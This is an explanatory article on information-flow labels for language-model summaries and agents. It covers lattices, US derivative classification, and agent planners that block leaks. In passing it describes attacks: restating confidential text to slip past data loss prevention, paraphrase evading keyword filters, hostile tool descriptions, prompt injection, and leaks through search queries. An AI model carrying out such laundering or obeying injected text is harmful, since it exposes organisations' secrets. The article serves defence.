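# Carrying classification labels through summaries and other text written by language models

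## Classification labels and why rewritten text loses them

Organisations classify their documents so that staff and software can tell which ones need protection. They usually do this by attaching a label to each file, such as General, Confidential or Highly Confidential, which determines the rules for reading, sending and storing it. When a language model summarises a Confidential document or merges it with others, the new text has no label until a person or a program assigns one. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs*, a guide for administrators, asks whether the summary of a Highly Confidential document should be Highly Confidential too. Most of the concepts for answering this question come from the theory of information flow, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s for ordinary programs.

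### What a label is and what it triggers

Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2023), in *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define a label as a metadata attribute that represents a data classification. Metadata is information about a file, such as its author or creation date, rather than its contents. The label records what kind of data the file holds, and a separate set of requirements sets out how to protect it. They separate the two because the legal definition of health information, for example, hardly changes, while encryption methods and storage systems keep changing. An organisation can therefore tighten its rules for health records without relabelling them.

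Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* describes how labels work in Office. The label is stored in clear text in the file's metadata, where other companies' software can read it, and it stays with the file wherever someone saves it. Each item has at most one sensitivity label from the organisation, and administrators rank the labels from least to most restrictive. Depending on its settings, a label can encrypt the file and limit who may open, edit or copy it, and it can add a watermark or a header. If a user swaps the label for a lower one, Office by default asks for a reason, which administrators can read later. Data loss prevention software, which watches for material leaving the organisation, can use the label to block an email or an upload. Some organisations apply labels with no protection attached, just to learn how much sensitive data they have.

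An access permission differs from a classification label in that it only determines whether a given person or program may open a given file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, point out that such a check restricts the release of information but not its propagation after a program has it. Permissions alone would ensure secrecy only if access were limited to programs that never leak data, and access control cannot identify those programs. Dorothy Denning made the same distinction in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, between a right to access information and a right to disseminate it.

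Some classification labels also control access to a file by encrypting it. According to Microsoft, Copilot, the assistant built into Office, can summarise such a file only if the user has the rights to view it and copy from it. This check applies when Copilot reads the file and does not determine who may later receive the summary.

### A briefing from three documents

An invented company will serve as the example from here on. Every Friday a language model writes its managers a one-page briefing from these documents:

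| Document | Label | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff newsletter | General | Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Emma | The new warehouse opens on 3 June. Halden, a supplier of castings, has won an industry prize. |
| Budget | Confidential | Ana, Ben, Carla | Operations has overspent by 4%. No travel until October. |
| Acquisition memo | Highly Confidential | Ana, Ben, Dev | The company will offer $40 million for Halden in September. Nobody should draw attention to Halden before then. |

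Ana runs the company, Ben manages its finances and Carla manages its operations. Dev is the lawyer and Emma works in sales. Dev may read the memo, which has the highest label, but not the budget, which has a lower one. This is because levels rank documents by the harm a leak would do, while reader lists depend on people's jobs.

### Order, lattice and join

Denning starts from a finite set of security classes (labels, in the vocabulary used here) and a relation, written →, that holds when information may flow from the first class to the second:

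```
General → Confidential     permitted
Confidential → General     forbidden
```

The relation has to be an order. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, since otherwise people could get around the ban on the direct flow by going through B. But the order need not rank every pair of labels. Denning imagines a system of medical, financial and criminal records in which a label is the set of record types a file may contain. Information in a file marked {medical} may flow into one marked {medical, financial}. Information may not flow in either direction between {medical} and {financial}, and neither label is more restrictive than the other.

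When a computation combines data, the result needs a label too. Denning gives it the join (now usually written ⊔) of the input labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them.

```
General ⊔ Confidential = Confidential
{medical} ⊔ {financial} = {medical, financial}
```

The result of combining two inputs should carry their join, the lowest label at or above both of theirs. The label has to be at least as high as each input's because, if the rules allowed a program to put a + b into c but not a by itself, anyone could set b to zero and put a there anyway. It should not be any higher because, if a and b may each flow into c separately, a program can copy both there and then combine them, so a ban on the combination would contradict permissions already given. A set of labels is a lattice if any two have both a join and a meet, which is the greatest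 label at or below both. A lattice therefore gives the designer a defined label for the combination of any two inputs.

Lists of readers fit the same scheme with the order reversed, because a shorter list is more restrictive. The join of two lists is their intersection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about AI agents, gives the example of two emails, one that Alex and Priya can read and one that Alex and Marco can read. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both. A system can also pair a level with a second kind of restriction and join each separately, as ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the 1960s, did with authority levels and project categories.

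For summaries, an important assumption in Denning's model is that the join depends on the labels of the inputs and not on the operation. For example, adding two salaries and multiplying a salary by zero give results with the same label, although the second result is always zero.

### Confidentiality, integrity and taint

So far the labels have limited where data may go. These are confidentiality labels. An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted or an untrusted source, and its purpose is to limit what the data may affect. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with the observation that the two mirror each other: confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, write both with the same join:

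```
Secret ⊔ General = Secret
untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted
```

Some works order integrity the other way round and take the meet, which gives the same result. One is *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between queries. Integrity is not an exact mirror of confidentiality, though, because a system can damage the integrity of its data without any outside influence, by computing wrongly. For example, a model that uses only a trusted source can misread the budget and report an overspend of 40%. An integrity label covers only the origin of a text, so a text labelled as trusted can still be false.

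Taint tracking puts labels to work while a program runs. It marks data at the source and then marks whatever the program derives from it:

```
note := read(budget)              note carries the mark
mail := "For Monday: " + note     mail carries the mark
```

Researchers have used taint tracking to catch phone apps that leak private data and malicious scripts on websites. It works well in these cases because the tracker can follow values through memory one instruction at a time.

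### Flows that copy and flows that decide

Information can move without anyone copying it. Denning calls a flow explicit when a statement transfers data, or something computed from it, and implicit when the data settles whether a statement runs:

```
b := c                    explicit flow from c to b
if a = 0 then b := c      also an implicit flow from a to b
```

Implicit flows are easy to miss because they can reveal information even when no assignment runs. For example, suppose b is 7 before the program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who sees that b is still 7 afterwards learns that a is not zero, even though the statement never changed b.

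The same thing can happen in the Friday briefing. If the model writes that trips are on hold until the autumn, it restates the budget in different words, which is still an explicit flow. If it leaves out Halden's prize because of the memo's request not to mention Halden, nothing from the memo appears in the briefing, and every sentence might come from the newsletter. But if Emma gets a copy and knows that the briefing always includes prizes, the omission gives her a reason to wonder about Halden. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents. A flow is explicit if parts of the source appear in the output, possibly transformed, and implicit if the source controls the decision without its content appearing.

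Remedies exist for ordinary programs. Fenton, whose design Denning describes, gave a label to the program's current position as well as to its data, so that whatever a program writes inside a branch takes on the label of the data that the branch depends on. *SPA* does this for an agent's written plan, where each step inherits the labels of the decisions that caused it to run. A branch that is not taken remains a problem, because no write occurs there for a run-time tracker to mark. Sabelfeld and Myers favour checking the program before it runs, because confidentiality is a property of all the paths a program could take and a run-time tracker follows only one.

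The strictest standard for both sorts of flow is noninterference, which requires that confidential data make no difference to anything an unauthorised person can see. In lecture slides, Zdancewic credits its original formulation to Goguen and Meseguer (1982). One can test for noninterference by running the system twice, changing only the confidential input, and comparing what an unauthorised person would see. For Emma, this would mean replacing the memo with a blank page and finding the briefing unchanged. Because models usually pick their words partly at random, a fair test compares the probabilities of the possible briefings rather than two single drafts.

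Noninterference requires that what a reader sees not depend on sources they may not read. A summary has to depend on its source, so the rule works only for readers who may read the sources anyway. For Emma to learn even that travel is off until October, someone has to permit an exception.

### Why a language model is a hard case

In the statement d := a + b * c, the inputs are a, b and c, so a compiler joins their three labels. A call to a language model doesn't list which inputs affect the output. The model reads its context (instructions, documents, earlier conversation) as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and any of them may affect any token it produces. *GIF* (2026), which tracks flows token by token, has to estimate a score between an output token and each token before it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers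 from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, calls label propagation through these models an open problem. It argues that for now one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all its inputs.

The remedy for implicit flows in a program is to inspect its branches in advance. That remedy is not available for a language model either, because the model's "branching" happens inside its numerical weights, as Cai and colleagues observe, and may leave no trace in the logs.

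Simple searches for restricted material in the finished text, an alternative to tracking it, fail when the material has been paraphrased. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, follow a log entry about a bug in "Project Titan", a codename under a non-disclosure agreement. The first rewrite turns it into an authentication issue in a "flagship project", and the second into "Improved login security". A filter searching for "Titan" finds nothing after the first rewrite. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reports the same weakness in detectors that match patterns of characters. In the briefing, "we expect to make more of our own castings next year" would reveal the memo's content without repeating any of its names, dates or figures.

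The label is no help at this point because it was stored in the file's metadata rather than in the text, and the model's output is a different file or no file at all. Newhouse and colleagues report that getting labels to "stick" as data moves was already among the largest classification challenges for most organisations, and they warn that labels may need updating when data is aggregated. The newer NIST draft, *Data Classification Practices* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates tools that find and label existing files but does not cover what happens to the data after it is labelled.

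Wu and Gong offer some evidence that the missing label matters. They built 200 scenarios in which agents from different departments pass messages along, and barred words like "Confidential" from the messages. Their system, which attaches a record of origin to each message, scored 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, but only 0.53 without that record. The drop is stronger evidence than the high score, because 160 of the scenarios are violations and a system that blocked everything would score 0.89.

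### Two ways to be wrong

Any method of labelling new text can err in two ways. In label laundering, restricted information ends up in a text whose label is lower than the information requires. This can be accidental or deliberate, and Microsoft warns of both careless users and attackers who have an agent restate sensitive content to evade data loss prevention. In over-classification, a text gets a more restrictive label than its content requires, so people cannot read or send things they need for their work.

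Whether a lost label counts as laundering depends on what the label was protecting. Wu and Gong treat "Improved login security" as laundered because it derives from a restricted source and no longer carries the restriction. They are right if the agreement covers the fact that the login system had a hole. If it covers only the name Titan, the phrase is harmless, and a label that kept it from customers would be over-classification. The wording and history of the text are not enough to decide which case applies. Government marking rules have had to deal with the same question for human authors.

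The cautious method, joining the labels of everything the model might have used, guards against laundering if the source labels are correct, but it over-classifies text. A join can raise a label but never lower it, so labels drift towards the top of the lattice as new text is derived from text that was itself derived, a process called label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers judged that label creep made systems that assign labels at run time too restrictive for general use, even though those systems could at least list the inputs of the programs they tracked.

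Giving every briefing the same label can eliminate one error, but only by accepting the other. Marking them all Highly Confidential ensures that no label is too low, but Carla, who is not on the memo's list, may then be unable to read that the warehouse opens on 3 June. If they are all marked General, everyone can read them, so Emma can read about the castings in any week when the model mentions them.

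## Which label a summary ought to carry

An organisation has to decide which label is correct for a model's text before anyone can build software to apply it. The US government has detailed rules for human authors who face the same decision, because its analysts regularly write new reports from secret ones. A company can borrow much from these rules, although they depend on markings that company documents usually lack.

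### What the US rules require of an author

The White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets three levels of secrecy according to the harm a leak could do. Leaking Confidential information could damage national security, leaking Secret information could cause serious damage, and leaking Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Only officials with "original classification authority" may classify information in the first place. Anyone who later paraphrases, restates or summarises it is doing derivative classification, and must mark the new text consistently with the source. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, issued new appeal procedures under it in *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026).

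A derivative classifier does not need the authority to classify, because someone else has already decided the classification. The classifier cannot change that decision, and must put their name or identifier on the new document and carry forward the markings that apply. An analyst who thinks a source is marked too high can challenge the marking but may not drop it from the summary.

The implementing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, requires authors to mark each portion of a document separately. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, tables and bullet points count too. The mark reflects only what that portion contains, so a Secret bullet point does not make the paragraph above it Secret. The document as a whole then takes the highest mark of any portion. If the invented company used this method, its Friday briefing might look like this:

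```
HIGHLY CONFIDENTIAL

(General)              The new warehouse opens on 3 June.
(Confidential)         Operations has overspent by 4%.
(Highly Confidential)  The company will offer $40 million for Halden
                       in September.

Marked by:         Ben
Derived from:      Multiple sources (newsletter, budget, acquisition memo)
Restricted until:  31 December
```

The date at the bottom also comes from the sources. An original classifier names a date or event at which the secrecy ends, and an author who uses several sources must carry over the longest period among them. Suppose the budget is restricted until 31 December and the memo is Highly Confidential until 30 September, when the offer will be public. The rule sets the level and the date separately, so the briefing takes its level from the memo and its date from the budget, and it stays Highly Confidential for three months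 in which neither source is. The rule also requires a list of sources, which lets somebody trace the problem later and correct it. If a source has no date, the author counts 25 years from the day it was written.

Under these rules, a summary's overall mark depends on the information the author put in, so it can be lower than the highest label among the sources. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020), a guide from a recruitment site for people with security clearances, describes an employee who has to summarise four documents on one page. Two are Secret, one is Top Secret and one is unclassified. The page uses only a few sentences from the Top Secret document, but they come from a section marked Top Secret, so the page is Top Secret. If those sentences had come from a paragraph marked (U), for unclassified, the page would be Secret.

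The author also has to consider what readers could infer. A course from the Defense Department's training centre for security staff (CDSE, 2012) was built on three concepts: "contained in", "revealed by" and compilation. Under "revealed by", the sentence about the company making more of its own castings needs the memo's label if a reader could infer the acquisition from it.

The provision closest to a language model's situation concerns databases. When software assembles a page in answer to a query and cannot determine how secret the results are, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the page to carry the highest level of anything in the database, even if the query returned only harmless rows. The page must also carry a warning against using it as a source for derivative classification. The warning limits label creep, because a writer who reuses a fact from the page has to look up its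 proper level elsewhere instead of copying the inflated one.

### When the highest source label is too low

Copilot at Work's blog post *Copilot for Microsoft 365* gives an example from a hospital whose labels run from C1 to C4, the most restrictive.

| File | Contents | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Patient list | Patient number, name, room | C3 |
| Conditions list | Patient number, medical condition | C2 |
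| Merged file | Name, room, medical condition | C3 by inheritance, C4 by content |

When Copilot merges the patient list with the conditions list, which names no one, the new file inherits the higher label, C3. But the merged file shows who has which illness, which neither list did, and under the hospital's own standard that combination belongs at C4. The user gets no prompt to reconsider the label because the file already has one.

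"Highest source label wins" could not have produced C4 whatever the files contained. When labels form a single ranking, the join of two labels is always one of the two, so the result can never be higher than every source. Denning's sets of record types avoid this limitation, because the join of two different types is higher than either. The hospital could do the same:

```
C3 ⊔ C2 = C3
{identity} ⊔ {condition} = {identity, condition}
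```

It could then give the combined label the protection of C4. But someone has to foresee which combinations are dangerous, and the method gives the top label to any text that draws on both lists, even a sentence like "The hospital has 212 patients, 30 of them with pneumonia."

Labeling the merged file C4 is useful if the file might reach people who could open only one of the lists, since the link between name and illness would be new to them. If everyone with access to C3 files can also open the conditions list, C4 adds no protection, because a nurse who can open both lists can match the patient numbers in a minute. This reasoning is similar to Denning's argument against labels above the join. In that case, the hospital should raise the label of the conditions list too.

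US rules call this classification by compilation, but they apply the term only to items that are individually unclassified. Under the White House order, officials may classify a collection of such items if together they reveal an association that merits classification and that none of them reveals alone. Each portion keeps its (U) mark, while the document as a whole carries the higher one. A note must explain when the portions are classified together and when they are not. Only an original classification authority may make this decision. An employee without that authority who writes something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

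Compilation can cause a leak even when no source has a restrictive label. Suppose the company's shared calendar shows that Ana will visit Halden's factory three times in June, and the visitors' book shows that a law firm known for mergers visited in the same week. Both records are labelled General, so the join of their labels is also General. If Emma asked a model for everything the company knew about Halden, the answer would put the two facts side by side, and she could guess what the memo says without anyone having opened it.

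### When the highest source label is too high

Now suppose the first paragraph of the acquisition memo gives only the date of the next board meeting, 12 June, which every employee already knows. The model writes a briefing from the newsletter and that paragraph. If the briefing takes the highest label among its sources, it is Highly Confidential and only Ana, Ben and Dev may read it. Carla may not, even though it only mentions a warehouse and a meeting. Under the US method, the paragraph would have its own mark, General, and the briefing would be General too.

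The method works only if someone has marked every paragraph of the source. Some agencies have waivers that excuse them from marking paragraphs in certain material, but those unmarked documents must warn readers not to use them as sources for derivative classification. Office files have a single label for the whole file, so a company that wants the finer rule has to mark paragraphs itself or have someone judge the finished text.

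Portion marks are most useful when a person copies a few lines out of a longer document. In March 2025 the US Secretary of Defense used the messaging app Signal to send the number of aircraft in a coming attack and the times of their strikes, two to four hours beforehand. In its report on the incident, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2025) recommended only that US Central Command review its procedures so that staff mark the portions of classified documents properly. Such marks show a person copying two lines how secret those lines are, though they would not have made Signal a secure channel.

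Marks on the source are not enough to determine the label of a summary written by a language model. A human author who copies the board date from the memo can usually say whether anything else in it affected what they wrote. The model has read the whole memo, and the request about Halden may have affected what the model left out. The board date is harmless, but the briefing should get the lower label only if there is good reason to think the rest of the memo did not affect it.

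The White House order also suggests changing the document so that fewer people need the restricted part. When only a small part of a text is classified, authors should, where practicable, move that part to a separate addendum or write a version for the lowest possible classification level. The company could send all its managers a page about the warehouse and the board meeting, and send a separate note about Halden only to Ana, Ben and Dev.

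### Provenance or content

A label inherited from a text's sources can be too high or too low, which is one reason to ignore the sources and label each text by its content. Whether to do this is the main choice in any labelling policy.

One advantage of labelling by provenance, meaning by the sources, is that the label is predictable. Ben knows before he asks for a summary of the budget that it will be Confidential. The label is also easy to audit, since anyone with the list of sources can work it out again. Microsoft recommends inheritance partly because security teams can check an output's label against its inputs. And it is hard to manipulate the label, because rewording a summary doesn't change its sources.

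The best reply to the case for provenance is that the US levels are defined by the damage a disclosure could do, and a source's label is only indirect evidence of the damage a summary could do. Inheritance also spreads any mistake in the original label. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* quotes the last government-wide counts, which were 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017. The agencies' data were poor, but if the counts are even roughly right, there were hundreds of derivative decisions for every original one. A defender of provenance can answer that an inherited mistake has a single origin, so an organisation with good source lists can correct the source's label and then find everything derived from that source.

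Labelling by content gets both of the awkward cases right. A competent reviewer would see names beside illnesses in the merged hospital file and choose C4, and would see nothing sensitive in the date of a board meeting. But the harm is often invisible in the text. A reviewer who has never heard of the acquisition will see nothing wrong with the sentence about castings, and the more closely the company guards a secret, the fewer people can check for it. Reviewers also disagree. The Knight First Amendment Institute says it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a document for release while the CIA insists that it stay secret. A user who dislikes a label can also keep rewording the text until the reviewer passes it.

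The usual answer to inconsistent judgement is to write the judgements down in advance. US agencies do this in classification guides, which list the secret elements of a subject and the level of each. An author who marks a text from a guide is also doing derivative classification, so the US system already combines provenance with content. But the guides are often poor. Inspectors for the Information Security Oversight Office read nine guides line by line and found faults in eight, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Two failed to give the level of each element, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the user. At another agency, which had a sound guide, none of the employees interviewed used it or knew that it existed.

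Most companies would probably do best to let a summary inherit its label by default and change the label after examining the content, with raising it made easier than lowering it. Copilot at Work proposes software that applies C4 to any file in which it detects both personal details and medical terms. If the software labels a file too high, this causes some inconvenience, and a colleague can correct it. The disclosure caused by a label that is too low can't be undone once Emma has read the briefing, so lowering a label should require a person with the authority to do it. This arrangement favours over-classification, and it is tolerable only if people can get a wrong label lowered without much trouble.

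### How often people get it wrong

People who apply the US rules make many mistakes, but nobody has good figures for how many of these are over-classification. In the most recent audit, during the 2024 fiscal year, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office visited five agencies and checked the markings on 161 classified documents, including whether each document's level was too high or too low. They found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the documents. The most common was a missing source list on a document that cited "multiple sources". Other documents had the wrong duration or named the wrong source.

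The 34% covers errors of every kind, and the office did not publish a separate rate for documents marked at too high a level. The sample also isn't representative of the government. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' classified information, and the inspectors had trouble finding documents to review. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were email replies and forwards. The result is still encouraging for builders of labelling systems, because the most common human error was in record-keeping, and software can automatically log each document it gives to a model.

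The evidence for over-classification is mostly expert opinion. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), from a panel that advises the President and Congress, describes chronic over-classification as an obstacle to sharing intelligence quickly. One of its examples is a summary of about 7,000 words by the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, covering the previous three years of intelligence reporting on al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan. The summary is still classified more than two decades later, against the commission's stated wishes. This case shows how long a summary can stay restricted, but not how common the problem is.

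The figures for cost are no better. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* puts the cost of classification at $8.8 billion in the 2009 fiscal year, without the intelligence agencies. That pays for protecting every secret, including those that deserve it, so it is not the cost of over-classification. More recent figures are erratic. The Information Security Oversight Office collected these totals from agencies for security clearance investigations alone:

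| Fiscal year | Reported spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | about $714 million |
| 2023 | about $300 million |
| 2024 | just over $983 million |

The office could not tell whether the falls up to 2023 were real or came from changes in accounting. A company therefore cannot apply an error rate or a cost from the government's experience to its own summaries. It would have to sample them and ask the people responsible for the sources what label each summary should have had.

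### What a written policy must settle

Microsoft advises administrators to decide whether inheriting the most restrictive source label is enough, whether some agents need further rules, and what to do about sources outside its labelling system. If nobody decides, each development team will make its own choice and the labels will be inconsistent.

Sources without a label need a default, but no single label suits them all. The US rules distinguish two situations. If an official has significant doubt about whether information needs classifying, the White House order says to leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, to choose the lower one. But when someone has already classified the information and part of the marking is missing, the classification stands. A company can make the same distinction. A public web page never needed a label and can count as General, while a spreadsheet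 exported from the budget system has probably lost its label and should get the budget's label. Choosing the lower level when in doubt suits a person who has examined the information, so it is a poor default for software that has not.

For compilation, the policy should list the combinations the company already knows are dangerous, such as names with illnesses or executives' travel with visits from merger lawyers. It also needs to name someone to decide about new combinations and specify what label the text carries until they do. The government's 30-day limit is too long for a briefing that goes out every Friday, so this person needs to be able to answer the same day.

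The policy must also specify who can override a label and how quickly. In the US system, the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority may lower its level. Anyone with authorised access may challenge a classification, and the order forbids retribution for doing so. Appeals go to a panel whose rulings bind the whole government unless the President reverses them. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that this panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, including requests from the public. More than half of the appeals are there because an agency missed a deadline. A company can avoid the same backlog by passing the decision to someone else, such as the document owner's manager, when the owner does not reply in time.

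The US rules require a named person on every derivative document, so when a model writes a summary, the policy should make either the user who asked for it or the owner of the system responsible for its label. A summary of several documents may also have several owners. The Knight First Amendment Institute blames decades of delay in releasing old records largely on agencies referring the same files to one another for separate reviews. If a briefing draws on both the budget and the acquisition memo, the policy has to specify whether Ben can lower its label alone or needs Dev's agreement.

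## Computing an output's label from everything the model read

A company that lets summaries inherit their labels needs software to work out what there is to inherit. A call to a language model does not report which inputs shaped its output, so the conservative rule counts everything the model received:

```
label(output) = label(prompt)
              ⊔ label(retrieved documents)
              ⊔ label(tool results)
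              ⊔ label(tool descriptions)
```

The last two terms matter for agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and calls tools such as a file search or an email client. The model's context includes descriptions of what each tool does and what arguments it takes. *SPA* counts these descriptions as a route of attack, because a hostile supplier can word one so that the model misuses the tool before the tool has returned anything. A description can also reveal sensitive information by itself, as one for a tool called "Halden offer calculator" would.

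### Levels, readers and trust

For the Friday briefing, the rule gives:

```
Levels:   General ⊔ Confidential ⊔ Highly Confidential
          = Highly Confidential

Readers:  {Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Emma} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Dev}
          = {Ana, Ben}
```

The Highly Confidential level alone doesn't determine who may read the briefing. If the company gave every text at that level the memo's reader list, Dev would receive the briefing and learn about the overspend, even though Dev may not open the budget. Intersecting the two reader lists excludes Dev, who isn't on the budget's list, and Carla, who isn't on the memo's.

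Now suppose the model also reads a web page about the price of castings. Anyone may read the page, but anyone may have written it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a system that checks agents' tool calls, give each text a pair of labels and combine the two halves separately:

```
memo        ({Ana, Ben, Dev}, trusted)
web page    (everyone, untrusted)
both        ({Ana, Ben, Dev}, untrusted)
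```

The combined label is stricter than either source's. A label computed this way provably can only stay the same or tighten, and it can tighten only a finite number of times. With five employees and two levels of trust, it can tighten at most six times, after which nobody may read the text.

Reader lists work well for email, where the sender and recipients make up the list. In Microsoft's example of the two emails, one is from Priya and the other is from Marco. Priya's email contains a preview of the quarterly sales, which Marco is not yet authorised to see. After Alex's agent has read both emails, its reply to Marco has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent is not allowed to send it on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

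The rule gives the same label, {Alex}, to a reply that only proposes a call on Thursday. But if the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, the reply's label would have been {Alex, Marco}. The order in which an agent reads therefore affects what it can send.

### The basic planner, step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest agent that follows the rule. A planner decides what to do next, and a loop around it calls the model and the tools. The planner stores the conversation so far and a context label, which is the join of the labels of every message in the conversation.

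1. A message arrives from the user or from a tool. The planner adds it to the conversation and joins its label into the context label.
2. The loop sends the whole conversation to the model. The response takes the context label, joined with the label of the tool descriptions.
3. If the response is a tool call, the call and all its arguments take the response's label. The loop checks them against a policy and stops if they fail.
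4. If they pass, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read. The process returns to step 1.
5. If the response is an answer for the user, the loop returns it with its label.

A confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only to recipients who are permitted to read it. An integrity policy requires a trusted label for any action with serious consequences, so instructions hidden in text the agent reads (prompt injection) can't trigger such an action.

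Suppose Ben asks the agent to write the briefing and email it to Ana and Carla:

| Step | Readers of the source | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | All five | All five |
| Newsletter | All five | All five |
| Budget | Ana, Ben, Carla | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Acquisition memo | Ana, Ben, Dev | Ana, Ben |
| Email to Ana and Carla | – | Blocked, because Carla is not a permitted reader |

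The check has to cover web searches too. After reading the memo, the agent could reveal the target by searching for "Halden factory valuation". *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a command line for agents, treats even a request to fetch a page as sending data, because the address can contain confidential text.

Step 3 can miss a leak if one tool both reads and sends. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. The context label is still low when the check runs, so the check allows the call, and the label rises only after the email is sent. Their system has each tool declare in advance what it will read, and checks the label that the call would produce.

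The idea of a context label predates language models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds on LIO, a programming library in which a "current label" summarises all the data a computation has read. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental version that updates its context label after every tool result.

### What the planner guarantees

A tool call runs only if its label satisfies the policy. That label covers all the messages the model had read before making the call, no matter how the model reworded them.

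Costa and colleagues connect this to a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the company's stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their confidential parts, and let g be the combined effect of the steps that the agent took. The property requires that

```
if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data,
then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all public data.
```

Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer can infer from which steps the agent took. If the agent sends Emma a copy of the briefing every Friday unless it has read something restricted, she can infer from a missing copy that it has. Noninterference would prevent this leak, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent that might have read confidential data could no longer call any tool that might write public data.

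The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The source labels are correct, and the system knows what data each tool may read and write.
- The model, its standing instructions and the tool descriptions are trusted and public, and so are the user's messages.
- Outsiders can see the effects of tool calls but not the exchanges with the model. Timing and the size of network traffic reveal nothing.
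- The model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, which is not usually true of models in ordinary use.

Assuming that the user's messages are public is risky for a system that labels summaries. If Ben pastes a sentence from the memo into his request, the framework still labels the request public by default, and the briefing may get too low a label. The framework allows other labels for messages, but labelling every request {Ben} would make Ben the only permitted reader of every briefing. A builder needs some way to label pasted text by its origin.

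The planner as described also runs its checks only before tool calls, and treats the query to the model and the answer to the user as harmless. If an outside company runs the model, the query discloses the memo to that company. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, counts the model as a sink, a point where data leaves the system, and checks what goes to it.

### How fast labels rise

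Suppose 2% of a company's documents are Highly Confidential and a summary draws on n of them, each picked independently. The summary avoids the top label only if every source does, so it inherits that label with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Sources | Chance of inheriting Highly Confidential |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

Among the 20-source summaries that inherit the label, 82% do so because of only one of their sources. Summaries of summaries inherit the label more often. A monthly report built from four weekly briefings, each with 20 new sources, draws on 80 documents and inherits the label 80% of the time.

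Reader lists can shrink even faster. If Carla is allowed to open 90% of the company's files, and her access to each source is again independent of her access to the others, the chance that she is allowed to open all 20 sources is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Sensitive documents cluster around certain projects, so real documents are not independent. Suppose the company has ten projects of equal size, and all the Highly Confidential documents belong to one of them, where they make up 20% of the files. The overall share is still 2%. A summary of 20 documents from that project inherits the label 99% of the time, and a summary of any other project never does. If people ask about each project equally often, the overall rate is 10% instead of 33%. But a briefing that takes two documents from every project inherits the label 36% of the time, slightly more than with independent sources. Clustering therefore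 helps people who work on one ordinary project, but not managers who want an overview.

Grouping sensitive work also helps when several agents share a task. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated agents that made 20 tool calls per task and passed labelled results to one another. They measured the share of calls that introduced a high label or ran under one. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered this share in every arrangement they tried, and so did using more agents, though that added connections to monitor. No arrangement eliminated the problem. Half of the tool calls in this comparison were sensitive, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what to expect in a company where 2% of documents are sensitive.

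Measurements on working agents combine the effects of confidentiality and integrity labels on task completion. Costa and colleagues ran the basic planner with GPT-4o on a set of simulated office tasks. When they turned the checks on, task completion fell from 75% to 37% for email and calendar work and from 93% to 20% for tasks in Slack, a messaging app. It did not fall for travel bookings, where most tools could act on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked.

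Kim and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and had nobody available to approve exceptions. Their agent completed all 24 runs in which the inputs were all trusted or all public, but only 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and confidential data. The first result overstates how well the rule works, because their policy let confidential data go anywhere as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted. A company that wants its reader lists enforced in every case can expect more refusals.

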